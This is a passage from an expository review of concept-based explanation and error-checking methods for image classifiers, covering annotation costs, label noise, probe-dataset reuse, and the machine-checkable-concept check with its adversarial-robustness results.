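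Ordinary adversarial attacks are a special case in which the rule includes no concepts and only requires the class to stay the same. Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that adding concepts to such a rule can only shrink the set of outputs that count as a successful attack, because the concepts have to remain in place while the class changes. They hope this will make the search more efficient and produce examples that are especially useful for retraining, but the smaller set could just as well make successful attacks harder to find.

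A network could also satisfy the rule and still be easy to fool. If an alteration removes both "octagonal" and "stop sign", the rule's condition is no longer met, so the rule still holds even though the network has missed the stop sign. Rule tests therefore have to be used alongside the ordinary test of whether the network predicts the right class. A broken rule may also reflect an error in one of the probes rather than in the network.

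*Attack logics, not outputs* is a short position paper without experiments. Dankworth and Schwalbe plan to test the method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and everyday photographs, with rules such as "a 1 contains a line". They expect a difficulty with retraining, because it changes the activations and the probes may then no longer detect their concepts. To avoid this, someone would have to freeze the earlier layers or retrain the probes along with the network.

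## What human annotation costs and where it stops scaling

Many objections to checks that use human concepts are mainly about how much human work they need. People who say human annotation cannot scale argue that each concept needs labelled examples, that the number of labels grows with the number of images times the number of concepts, and that someone has to decide which concepts belong to which class. They also argue that if a person has to read each explanation, that person's time limits how many predictions anyone can check.

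All four premises are partly true, but they concern costs that arise at different times. A laboratory can pay for a label once and use it for years, but must pay for reading with every prediction.

### Examples for each concept

Every method described so far needs labelled examples of each concept, but possibly not many. In the TCAV test on dumbbells, 30 images per concept were enough. At that rate, all 112 bird attributes would need 3,360 images, which would take less than five hours to label at five seconds per image.

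This assumes that someone has already found the images, and rare concepts take much longer to find. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the images in Pascal but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k, two of the collections that make up Broden (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*). Finding 30 dogs means looking through about 250 images from Pascal or 6,000 from ADE20k. An image search can find dogs, but not a particular kind of cyst in a knee x-ray. The eight x-ray findings that Koh and colleagues left out each appeared in at most 5% of the training images, and including them had made the model's severity grades worse.

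A concept learned from a small set of examples can also be less reliable, as with the probes that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained on 50 images of each object.

### Images times concepts

Labelling 11,788 bird photographs for 112 attributes each takes 1,320,256 labels. At five seconds per label, that is about 1,830 hours, or most of a year's full-time work for one person. A table with one row for each of the 200 species needs only 22,400 entries, which would take about 31 hours at the same speed.

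Five seconds per label is an assumption, and it may be too high. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* that the 112 yes-or-no labels come from 28 questions with several possible answers. Someone who says a bird's belly is yellow has also said it isn't blue. That leaves 11,788 × 28 = 330,064 questions, or about 460 hours at five seconds each, although choosing from a list of colours probably takes longer than answering yes or no.

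People can work faster than that. When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked online workers to judge whether each of 32 concepts was present in an image, the median time was 46.2 seconds, or 1.4 seconds per concept. At that speed, the 1.3 million bird labels would take about 530 hours. But the workers noticed only 56.8% of the concepts that were present, so labels made this quickly would contain many mistakes.

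The study paid its workers $12 an hour, so even 1,830 hours of work would cost about $22,000. That is not much for a dataset that researchers still use more than a decade later. Ordinary photographs are therefore affordable to annotate, even though they need a large number of labels.

Medical labels require more expensive annotators. In the knee x-ray data, two radiologists graded each image for overall arthritis severity. If they disagreed about whether a knee was in the two lowest grades, or about whether it had improved or worsened between visits, a third radiologist graded it too. If the third agreed with neither, all three met to reach a consensus. Two readers also graded narrowing of the joint space, under a similar procedure. Each of the other findings had only one reader, so the project used most of its expert time on the overall severity grade and relied on a single opinion for most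 of the concepts.

The radiologists also recorded most findings only for patients who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed an earlier analysis and entered zero, assuming that patients without arthritis had none of the findings. Many of the labels are therefore guesses, though probably good ones, rather than expert readings. Because of these zeros, the findings could not separate most knees of grade 0 from those of grade 1, so Koh and colleagues had to merge the two grades.

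Expert labels are cheaper when they come from work that experts have already done. Chauhan and colleagues use a collection of 223,414 chest x-rays with 13 concepts each, or 2.9 million labels, taken from radiologists' written reports. They note that the concepts require different levels of expertise. Someone without medical training can spot a fracture or a support device, but identifying an enlarged heart takes a nurse or physician, and some findings take a radiologist. The cost of a label therefore depends on the concept, and the bird figures are little help in estimating the cost of annotating x-rays.

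### Fewer x-rays, more labels

Concept labels can reduce the number of images a model needs. Koh and colleagues trained a sequential bottleneck on about 25% of the knee data, and it was about as accurate as a standard model trained on all the data.

The saving is in x-rays, not in labels. The full training set has 21,340 x-rays, and a standard model needs one severity grade for each. A quarter of the set is 5,335 x-rays, but a bottleneck needs a grade and ten findings for each, or 58,685 labels in total. Let $a$ be the cost of obtaining and grading another x-ray and $b$ the cost of labelling one finding. The bottleneck is cheaper if

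$$\tfrac{1}{4}(a + 10b) < a, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad b < 0.3a$$

If a new graded x-ray costs $100, annotating each finding has to cost less than $30 to be worthwhile. Koh and colleagues expect annotation to be worthwhile in medicine, where collecting more data may require an invasive procedure and a doctor has to look at each image anyway.

On the bird data, the bottleneck models did not reduce the need for training data to a comparable extent. The independent and sequential bottlenecks were less accurate than the standard model at every training set size, and the joint bottleneck was slightly more accurate only when data were scarce.

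Koh and colleagues also analysed a simplified case that suggests when to expect a saving. They assume that the concepts and the target are both linear functions of $d$ input numbers plus random noise. With $k$ concepts and a very large training set, they prove that

$$\frac{\text{excess error of the independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error of the standard model}} \le \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

Excess error is the part of the error that more training data could remove, and $r$ is the variance of the noise in the concept labels divided by that in the target labels. Suppose there are 10 concepts and 1,000 input numbers, so $k/d$ is 0.01. If $r$ is 0.1, the bottleneck has at most 10% of the standard model's excess error. If the concept labels are as noisy as the target labels, $r$ is 1 and the bound rises to about 50%. Real networks are not linear, but the formula shows why the quality of the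 labels matters as well as their number, since careless annotation can remove the advantage of using concepts.

### Deciding which concepts belong to which class

An automatic check also needs a list of the concepts that people expect for each class. This list does not grow with the number of images, so for birds it takes less labor than any other part of the work. But it does grow with the number of classes and concepts. Matching Broden's 1,197 labels to the 365 scene types in the widely used Places365 dataset would take 436,905 decisions, or about 600 hours at five seconds each. Many would involve unlikely pairs, such as horses and hockey arenas.

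Koh and colleagues made this table for the bird data by taking a majority vote to clean up noisy labels. Each label came from a single online worker who was not a bird expert, and some workers called a species' belly red while others called it rufous, a reddish brown.

Asking three workers instead of one would have raised the number of labels to almost 4 million. The vote needs no extra labels because each species has about 59 photographs, and so about 59 answers to every question. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time, and a majority of 59 is almost never wrong.

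Workers who confuse red with rufous do not make independent mistakes. Suppose a species has 60 photographs, and 27 workers call the belly red, 27 call it rufous and 6 call it brown. A rule that requires more than half of the photographs to show an attribute would leave the species with no belly colour, although 90% of the workers called it red or rufous.

The vote also erases real differences within a species, such as those Koh and colleagues mention between the sexes and between young and adult birds. Male red-winged blackbirds, for example, are black with red shoulders, while females are streaky brown. If two thirds of the photographs show males, the vote labels every female black. A check that relied on this table could then reject a female that the network had identified correctly, because her colour would not match the table.

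### When annotators choose their own words

Annotators may also disagree about what the concepts are. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) let five annotators invent their own concepts for 12 bird species. They added a small network for each species to a bird classifier. Each network reproduced the classifier's score for its species from 5 numbers instead of 4,096. For each photograph, they made heat maps of the regions that activated these numbers and kept the maps that together accounted for at least 90% of the evidence in favour of the species. This gave 1,502 maps for 691 photographs. The annotators sorted the maps into groups that made sense to them and named the groups.

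The annotators largely agreed on which maps were meaningful. On average, two annotators both named 79% of the maps that at least one of them named. They also grouped the maps similarly. When Hamidi-Haines and colleagues matched each group from one annotator with at most one group from another, the matched groups contained 78% of the maps that both had named. The figure ranged from 69% for mallards and common terns to 96% for red-winged blackbirds. When one group could match several smaller ones, the average rose to 91%. These figures are not corrected for chance, so they may be too high where annotators made only a few large groups.

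Annotators agreed less on names than on groups. Matched groups had equivalent names only 57% of the time, even though "beak" and "nose" counted as equivalent. Also counting pairs where one name covered part of the other, such as "wing" and "wing and eye", raised the figure to 98%, so most disagreements were about how finely to divide the bird. This still matters for an automatic check, because a program looking for "eye" will not find it if the annotator wrote "head". A fixed set of questions avoids the problem, but someone has to write the questions first.

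For most species, the annotators left 20% to 40% of the maps unnamed. Some of these maps highlighted the edge of the picture or unclear background, and others were understandable but had too few similar maps to form a group. The annotators could name at least part of the evidence for the vast majority of photographs, but most annotators could name all of it for fewer than half. Hiring more annotators would not help much, since different people usually left the same maps unnamed.

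### Training on wrong labels

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how training on wrong labels affects a model. They used the bird photographs and the images of 50 kinds of animal described earlier, and flipped each yes-or-no concept label with a fixed probability before training. The last column of the table gives the accuracy after they corrected every concept by hand in the trained model.

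| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy, birds | Class accuracy, birds | Class accuracy, animals | Class accuracy with all concepts corrected, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 86.5% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 82.3% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 41.9% | 53.1% |

Concept accuracy hides most of the damage to the bird model because about 90% of the correct labels are "absent", and a model that always answered "absent" would be right that often. This imbalance also helps explain why the damage is so great. Of every 100 labels, about 10 should be "present". If 20% of the labels flip, 8 correct "present" labels remain and 18 false ones appear, so fewer than a third of the "present" labels are true.

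With 20% of labels flipped, average accuracy was 66.5% for the concepts that Park and colleagues class as susceptible to noise, about a quarter of the total, and 99.0% for the rest. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all susceptible. Average accuracy over all concepts would therefore look reassuring even if the most influential concepts were wrong.

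Real annotators do not make mistakes at random like this. Someone answering a single question about belly colour is unlikely to tick several wrong colours. If the flips are independent for each photograph, a majority vote within each species would also remove nearly all of them at the 20% level, but it cannot remove mistakes that many workers share. The experiment measures how sensitive a bottleneck is to wrong labels, but not how much harm the mistakes in the original bird data would do.

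One of the two remedies Park and colleagues tried was sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights that still work well when changed slightly. With 20% of labels flipped, it raised accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2%. With clean labels, it raised accuracy slightly more, from 74.3% to 79.0%, so it improves training in general rather than specifically correcting for bad annotation.

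The other remedy is to have a person correct the concepts the model is least certain about. After five corrections per photograph, a model trained with the new method on labels that were 20% wrong reached 75.2%, slightly better than an ordinary model trained on clean labels and left uncorrected. Choosing the five concepts at random gave only 59.9%. At five seconds per correction, this adds 25 seconds of human work to every prediction, so saving money on careful labelling before training means paying for corrections for as long as the model is used.

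### How far annotations can be reused

Researchers can often reuse annotations instead of having people label everything again for each network, which would soon become too expensive. AmI needs its face parts labelled only once, and analysts have used Broden to study many different networks. Researchers call a concept-labelled dataset a probe dataset when they use it this way, to look for concepts in a network that is already trained.

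Reusing an annotated probe dataset assumes that a concept means the same thing there as in the network's own data. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with a network that sorts photographs into the 365 scenes of Places365. They explained it twice, once with the 19,733 images of ADE20k and once with the 10,103 images of Pascal.

A simple method that predicts the network's output from the labelled concepts gave very different explanations of the same network depending on whether the labels came from ADE20k or Pascal. With ADE20k, the most important concepts for "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink. With Pascal, they were a plaything and a road, which is an absurd explanation. Dogs were also important for corn fields with Pascal, but not with ADE20k.

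The choice of dataset also affected Network Dissection. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 units with ADE20k and again with Pascal, and 60 of them received very different labels. One unit was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Some units may respond to both concepts, but the score for the other dataset's label was usually below the 0.04 cut-off, so an analyst with only one of the datasets would not have noticed.

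The TCAV comparison covered 32 concepts, each with one concept activation vector from each of two datasets. The probes were good at recognising the concepts in their own dataset, with average AUCs of 92% and 88%, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1. Two accurate probes can point in different directions because a layer with hundreds of activations offers many ways to separate two sets of images. The TCAV score depends on the direction, so it can differ even when both probes look equally trustworthy.

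Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is that the two datasets differ in content, such as the number of dogs. They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but acknowledge that few large datasets have concept labels. An analyst whose images are unlike any of these has to annotate a new dataset.

### Concepts that are harder to recognise than classes

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that concepts were harder to learn than the scenes or species they are used to explain, although people usually assume that a network recognises simple concepts first and then combines them, for example using a bed to recognise a bedroom. They used normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the images that show something above the others, corrected for how rare it is. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the Places365 scenes. For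 the bird data, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species.

The comparison is not quite even, because the scene scores came from a network trained to recognise scenes, while the concept scores came from simple linear classifiers on top of a network trained for something else. Koh's bottleneck model, a whole network trained to predict the bird attributes, recognised them well, though it helped that the labels were the same for every bird of a species.

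The concepts that appear in actual explanations are also often harder to learn than the scenes they explain. For ten random scenes, Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the five most important concepts according to IBD, a method that splits a prediction into contributions from concepts. Of these 50 concepts, 36 were harder to learn than their scene. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its five concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" down to 9.6% for "screen door". Easier concepts did not always make better explanations, as with "shanties", the easiest concept for an indoor store.

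Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. If a network is better at recognising bathrooms than toilets, it probably doesn't rely on toilets alone. But several weak clues together can be more reliable than any one of them. If a network had five independent clues and each was right 70% of the time, a majority of them would be right 84% of the time. A hard concept may therefore still contribute to a prediction, so the rule would sometimes exclude concepts that the network uses. The rule would also reduce annotation work by shortening the list of concepts, but only after people had labelled enough examples to find out which concepts were too hard.

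### Concepts that nobody thought to label

Even a carefully labelled dataset contains only what someone chose to label. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) compared human labels with the concepts that a network used. They built an image classifier that learns concepts without labels and computes each class score as the exact sum of those concepts' contributions. For one picture of a school bus, a concept that responds to yellow contributed 4.3% of the "school bus" score.

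They then compared these concepts with PartImageNet, a collection of images in which people have outlined the parts of objects. Some of the model's concepts were missing from the annotations, including a ship's mast, grass, a helmet and a floral dress. Others divided the object differently. For example, the model had separate concepts for a minivan's windows and the blaze on a dog's face, and neither matched an annotated part. As with Network Dissection, a test that rewards overlap with human outlines would score these concepts badly.

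Parchami-Araghi and colleagues show this with examples but do not count how often it happens. Most of the missing concepts have ordinary names, so annotators could add them. But to add helmets, for example, annotators would first have to learn that the network uses them, then go through the whole collection again to outline them. A list drawn up before anyone has examined the network may miss concepts the network uses, however much labour went into it.

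### Reading the explanations

When a person reads every explanation, the number of concepts matters again. To find out how many concepts people can handle, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 online workers who knew little about machine learning. All the workers had to work out which of four classes the network had predicted. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which concepts were present in an image. A fourth group saw ten example images per class instead.

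| Explanation | Median time per image | Share of present concepts noticed | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows the class implied by the concepts the workers marked. With more concepts, workers took longer and missed more of them, but the class was right about equally often with 8 concepts and with 32. None of the three concept groups did much better than example images, which took less time and required no concept labels.

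Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts, based mostly on people's stated preferences. Participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts were correct and chose the number they preferred. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Nobody tested how well people recognise 64 concepts, and performance declined gradually, with no sharp drop at a particular number. A radiologist who knows the findings well might cope with more. Still, the result makes it doubtful that a person could use an explanation that draws on all 1,197 labels in Broden.

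Reading time sets a firmer limit. At 17.4 seconds per image, one person could check about 1,650 predictions in an eight-hour day without breaks, and at 46.2 seconds about 620. A system that makes a million predictions a day would need about 600 people even with only 8 concepts. A real check may take somewhat less time per image, because a reader who is shown the detected concepts doesn't have to search for each one.

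One way to reduce the work is to ask only about the concepts that matter most for a particular prediction. Chauhan and colleagues designed a program that chooses these questions for a concept bottleneck. It gives each concept a score,

$$\text{score} = \alpha \cdot \text{uncertainty} + \beta \cdot \text{influence} - \gamma \cdot \text{cost}$$

and asks about the one with the highest score. Uncertainty measures how unsure the model is about the concept, and influence measures how much the answer is likely to change the prediction. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are tuned on separate data.

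Suppose "enlarged heart" has an uncertainty of 0.8, an influence of 0.6 and a cost of 0.5, because a physician has to judge it. "Support device" has an uncertainty of 0.4, an influence of 0.1 and a cost of 0.1. If all three weights are 1, the scores are 0.9 and 0.4, so the program selects "enlarged heart" for annotation. If the hospital is short of physicians and raises the cost weight $\gamma$ to 3, the scores become −0.1 and 0.2, and the program selects "support device" instead.

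On bird images, chest x-rays and knee x-rays, this method was 5–10% more accurate with five questions per image than competing ways of choosing questions. The experiments took the answers from the datasets, so they did not measure how long real experts would take or how often they would be wrong. Five questions are far fewer than 112, but someone still has to answer them for every image.

### One-off and recurring costs

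Labelling images and filling in a table of classes are one-off costs as long as the classes, concepts and kind of image stay the same, because any number of networks can use the same labels. The bird labels date from 2011, and Park and colleagues still used them in 2025. The cost per prediction becomes negligible over millions of predictions.

Annotators have to repeat most of this work for a new domain. A hospital with labelled findings for knees can't use them for chests, and may need different specialists to label those. The results for ADE20k and Pascal suggest that even an everyday concept such as "ceiling" may need new examples when the photographs change. Changes within a domain take less work. Adding one species to the bird table takes 112 new entries, and adding one attribute takes 200.

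Reading explanations and correcting concepts take human time for every new prediction. At 17.4 seconds each, reading the explanations for about 380,000 predictions would take about as long as the 1,830 hours of bird labelling. A check can therefore cover only as many domains and concepts as people have time to label, and as many predictions as they have time to read explanations for.

A program that compares detected concepts with a list removes most of the reading. In the earlier example with 1,000 "zebra" predictions, a person would look only at the 85 that the check rejected, which would take about 25 minutes instead of almost five hours. But nobody would look at the 60 wrong predictions that the check accepted.

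## Concepts defined by class labels instead of annotators

A program can compare detected concepts with a list, but people still have to label examples of each concept and write the list. Nanda and colleagues avoid both tasks by deriving concepts from class labels, which the training data already contain. A machine-checkable concept (MACC) is whatever inputs from a chosen group of classes share and other inputs lack. These concepts have no names, and people don't need to be able to recognise them.

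### Seven concepts from three classes

Every group of one or more classes defines one concept. $K$ classes therefore give $2^K - 1$ concepts, because each class can be in or out of a group and the empty group doesn't count. For example, cat, dog and zebra give seven concepts. Nanda and colleagues use this example and give the right total, but their list omits dog/zebra. The table shows all seven.

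| Concept | Cat | Dog | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | yes | no | no |
| dog | no | yes | no |
| zebra | no | no | yes |
| cat/dog | yes | yes | no |
| cat/zebra | yes | no | yes |
| dog/zebra | no | yes | yes |
| cat/dog/zebra | yes | yes | yes |

Each column is the check's expected pattern for that class. The columns for cats and dogs differ in four rows ("cat", "dog", "cat/zebra" and "dog/zebra"), and the columns for any other two classes also differ in four rows.

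The concept "cat/dog" might correspond to paws, but Nanda and colleagues point out that it could equally correspond to the absence of stripes or to some combination of features. The definition doesn't specify which. Some groups of classes, such as cats and kites, may share nothing useful. Nanda and colleagues suggest dropping a concept if the network detects it poorly.

A dataset with 100 classes would have about 10³⁰ concepts, so the main experiments use only pairs of classes. Ten classes form 45 pairs, with each class in nine of them, and 100 classes form 4,950 pairs. CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, has 40,000 training images and therefore needs 198 million concept labels. A program can fill these in immediately from the class labels, whereas people would need 275,000 hours at five seconds per label.

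### The detector layer and the check

To detect the concepts, Nanda and colleagues add a layer with one output per concept to a trained network. A sigmoid function turns each output into a probability, and a concept counts as detected if its probability is above 0.5. In their experiments, the new layer uses the same activations as the layer that computes the class scores. Training changes only the new layer's weights, so the network's class predictions stay the same. They say that training the whole network on classes and concepts together gave similar results.

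The check accepts a prediction if

$$\frac{\text{number of concepts that match the predicted class}}{\text{number of concepts}} \ge t$$

where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. An expected concept matches if the detector finds it, and any other concept matches if the detector doesn't find it.

Suppose the network labels a photograph "cat". If the detector finds exactly the four concepts in the cat column, the share is 7/7 and the check accepts the prediction. If it misses "cat/zebra", the share is 6/7, or about 0.86, which passes a threshold of 0.8 but not one of 1.0. If an adversary alters the photograph so that the network labels it "dog" but the detector still finds the cat concepts, the share drops to 3/7, or about 0.43, because the cat and dog columns agree in only three rows. The check then rejects the prediction.

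Under the check's formula, a higher threshold can only reduce the number of accepted predictions. Nanda and colleagues say so when they define the check and again in an appendix, but in their discussion of the results they write, presumably by mistake, that a higher threshold accepts more predictions and makes the accepted ones less accurate.

### How many errors the check catches

Nanda and colleagues tested the check on CIFAR-100 and two ten-class datasets, CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes and shoes). They set the threshold to 0.98 for CIFAR-100 and 1.0 for the ten-class datasets, where a single mismatch among the 45 concepts therefore causes a rejection.

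The first five columns of the table come from their results. The last two are calculated from those results and are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| Dataset | Accuracy without check | Share accepted | Accuracy if accepted | Accuracy if rejected | Errors caught | Correct predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 42% | 5% |
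| Fashion-MNIST | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 91% | 25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 28% | 8% |

Accepted predictions are more accurate than rejected ones on all three datasets, but on two of them the check misses most of the errors. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the check accepts about 9,100 predictions, about 640 of them wrong, and rejects about 900, about 470 of them wrong. It catches 470 of 1,110 errors, or about 42%. On Fashion-MNIST it catches about nine in ten errors, but it also rejects a quarter of the correct predictions.

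Using more concepts makes the check slightly stricter. With the 120 groups of three classes instead of the 45 pairs, it accepted 89% of the CIFAR-10 predictions, and 94% of those were correct. By the same calculation, it caught about half of the errors.

Rejected images also tend to be harder for people. Nanda and colleagues showed 344 CIFAR-10 images to 150 online workers for one second each and asked them to choose one of the ten classes. Their accuracy was about 91.25% on images with accepted predictions and 83.19% on images with rejected ones. The workers also disagreed more with one another about the rejected images.

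The workers were right 83.7% of the time on images that the network had misclassified and the check had accepted. These images were about as hard for people as the rejected ones, yet the detector found exactly the concepts of the wrong class in them.

The number of detected concepts can also help identify unclear images. Every CIFAR-10 image should show nine concepts. Among rejected images on which no more than half of the workers agreed, 75.4% had fewer than six detected concepts, compared with 47.7% of the other rejected images. However, only 72 of the 10,000 test images had fewer than six, so a low count accounts for a small part of the network's mistakes.

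### A threshold that an empty result can pass

The results for CIFAR-100 need more caution. Nanda and colleagues report 4,095 concepts, but 100 classes form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, so 4,095 is probably a typo. Using the correct number exposes a problem with the threshold of 0.98.

Each class belongs to 99 pairs. If the detector finds no concepts in an image, it misses the 99 that the predicted class should have and correctly reports the other 4,851 as absent. The share of matches is 4,851/4,950, which is exactly 0.98. The check accepts any share that reaches the threshold, so it would accept this image whatever class the network predicted. For any number of classes, an empty result scores

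$$1 - \frac{K-1}{K(K-1)/2} = 1 - \frac{2}{K}$$

With ten classes this is 0.80, well short of the threshold of 1.0 used for those datasets.

The CIFAR-100 threshold allows 99 mismatches. If the detector finds $h$ expected and $w$ unexpected concepts, the number of mismatches is $(99 - h) + w$, so the check accepts the prediction whenever $w$ is no larger than $h$. For example, a "boy" prediction would pass if the detector found only ten of the 99 concepts expected for boys, along with ten unexpected ones.

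This follows arithmetically from the published definitions, but Nanda and colleagues do not report it. They plot the number of detected concepts per image only for CIFAR-10, so it is unclear how many of the accepted CIFAR-100 predictions had few concepts or none. The detector must have found concepts in some images, since the check rejected 16% of the predictions, and those were much less accurate. Even so, "accepted" has a much weaker meaning for CIFAR-100 than for the other two datasets.

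### Two readings of one network

The main objection to machine-checkable concepts is that they are functions of the class label. Anyone who knows that an image shows a cat can fill in all seven concepts without looking at the image. The detector therefore learns from the same information as the class layer and uses the same activations. The check compares two predictions from one network and uses no outside knowledge.

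Disagreement between the two readings is still informative, because it suggests that the image lies in a region where the network's predictions are uncertain. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both readings are likely to be wrong in the same way if the activations misrepresent the image.

Nanda and colleagues motivate checking explanations with the example of a classifier that recognizes wolves by the snow around them, but their own check would probably miss this problem. If every wolf in the training data stands in snow and no other class does, the detector can learn to find the wolf concepts from the snow, just as the class layer can learn to predict "wolf" from it. A husky in snow would then get both the label "wolf" and the concepts of a wolf. With a human-annotated concept of snow, a person could at least see what the prediction depended on.

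This failure would show up if the data shifted, for instance if wolves began to appear on grass. Nanda and colleagues tested whether accepted predictions were correct and whether they resisted attack, but not whether they stayed reliable under such a shift.

The concepts also may not explain the network's predictions. The detector layer sits beside the class layer, and the class scores don't depend on its output. The check shows that a probe can detect a concept in the activations, but not that the network uses the concept in its prediction.

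### The same idea in coding theory

Describing each class by a pattern of yes-or-no answers is much older than deep networks. *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Dietterich and Bakiri, 1995) describes a method that gives each class a codeword, which is a string of zeros and ones. A separate yes-or-no classifier predicts each position, and the input is assigned to the class whose codeword differs from the predictions in the fewest positions. If any two codewords differ in at least $d$ positions, the code can correct $(d-1)/2$ wrong answers, rounded down.

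The seven concepts for cat, dog and zebra form such a code, with a distance of four between any two classes. But Dietterich and Bakiri show that three classes allow only three useful positions. "Cat or dog" is just "zebra" with the labels reversed, so a learning algorithm will tend to make the same mistakes on both. Because of such pairs, the distance of four counts two differences twice. The concept that all three classes share is always present, so it can't help tell them apart. The seven concepts therefore reduce to three (cat, dog and zebra), which the class layer already predicts.

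$K$ classes allow up to $2^{K-1} - 1$ distinct questions, or 511 for ten classes. In the code of 45 pairs, cat and dog each have eight concepts that the other lacks, so they differ in 16 concepts. In principle, this is enough to correct seven wrong answers.

A large distance helps only if errors in the answers are fairly independent. Dietterich and Bakiri expected the errors to be strongly correlated, because the same algorithm learned every position from the same training data. Their codes still improved accuracy on most of their tasks, and they left the reason as an open problem. Correlated errors are an even greater concern for machine-checkable concepts, because all the detectors share one set of activations.

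Human attributes can also form a code. Dietterich and Bakiri describe the digits from 0 to 9 by six attributes, such as "contains a vertical line" and "contains a closed curve". The codewords for 4 and 5 differ in only one position. As printed, the codewords for 0 and 8 are identical, although Dietterich and Bakiri write that every codeword is distinct. A check based on these six attributes could therefore never detect that a network had mistaken a 0 for an 8. Concepts defined by pairs of classes avoid this weakness, because with ten classes every codeword differs from every other in 16 positions.

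Human attributes describe something visible. After the majority vote, the bird attribute labels were also functions of the class, but people had chosen "black wings" to describe how some species look, so anyone can check a photograph and see if the model is wrong about the wings. This check isn't possible for "dog/truck", one of the concepts in the CIFAR-10 experiment, because people can't judge whether a photograph shows it.

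Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the similarity to output codes, but say that such codes lack a conformity check with a built-in option to reject. Others had already added rejection. Dietterich and Bakiri compared the distances to the nearest and second-nearest codewords and rejected inputs when the difference was small. *A Framework for Multiclass Reject in ECOC Classification Systems* (Marrocco, Simeone and Tortorella, 2007) proposed one rule based on the reliability of the final output and another based on the reliability of the individual yes-or-no classifiers. *Design of reject rules for ECOC classification systems* (Simeone, Marrocco and Tortorella, 2012) tested both approaches on standard datasets. The 2020 work seems to be new in keeping the ordinary class prediction and using the code only to check it.

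### Confidence does as well on accuracy

If the concepts add no knowledge, the network's class scores should reveal its errors about as well as the concept check. Nanda and colleagues tested this by comparing their check with temperature scaling. This method, by Guo and colleagues, corrects a network's probabilities by dividing all the class scores by the same number before the softmax. Analysts choose this number on separate data so that, for example, predictions with a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Dividing the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 from the earlier example by 2 lowers the probability of "zebra" from 0.66 to 0.50 but doesn't change the predicted class.

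They then accepted only predictions whose corrected probability exceeded a threshold, and varied the threshold to accept different shares of the test images. When both methods accepted the same share of images, the accepted predictions were about as accurate as those accepted by the concept check. Temperature scaling needs one additional number, while the concept check needs a layer with 45 or 4,950 outputs.

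Corrected probabilities may not be the strongest alternative. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022) compared a wide range of methods for detecting a classifier's errors and found that a simple baseline using the softmax probabilities did best overall. In *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025) cite experiments in which correcting the probabilities often made no difference to error detection or made it worse.

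Nguyen and colleagues also tested a check that uses named concepts, such as "humps on back" for a camel. It assigns high confidence to a class if the concepts that best fit the image all belong to that class. With one network on CIFAR-10, it ranked a random correct prediction above a random wrong one 89.0% of the time, compared with 88.9% for plain confidence. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the correct predictions, it also accepted 52.7% of the wrong ones, compared with 58.7% for plain confidence. With another network, the two methods were almost equal on both measures.

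For comparison, the check by Nanda and colleagues accepted about 95% of the correct CIFAR-10 predictions and 58% of the wrong ones. We can't rank the methods by these numbers because the networks differ, but the results suggest that replacing unnamed concepts with named ones improves the detection of ordinary errors only modestly, if at all. A name can still help a person understand what went wrong.

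### What an attacker has to change

The best reply to the objection is that two readings of one network may be harder to fool than one, even if they contain the same knowledge. Nanda and colleagues used four standard attacks to change the predicted class of half of the test images that the network had classified correctly. On Fashion-MNIST, the check rejected at least 99% of the altered images for every attack. On CIFAR-10, it rejected at least 98% for three of the attacks but only 41% for DeepFool, which looks for a very small change that just crosses a class boundary. On CIFAR-100, it rejected between 45% and 50%.

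These attacks ignored the concepts, so an attacker who knew about the check might do better. Nanda and colleagues therefore adapted one of the four, projected gradient descent, which alters an image in many small steps. Their version had to change the predicted class and also make the image show the new class's concepts. They measured the size of the change to an image as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

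| Dataset | Change the class only | Pass the concept check too | Pass the confidence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.31 ± 0.20 | 5.31 ± 5.62 | 0.35 ± 0.20 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.26 ± 0.14 | 3.16 ± 2.85 | 0.49 ± 0.22 |

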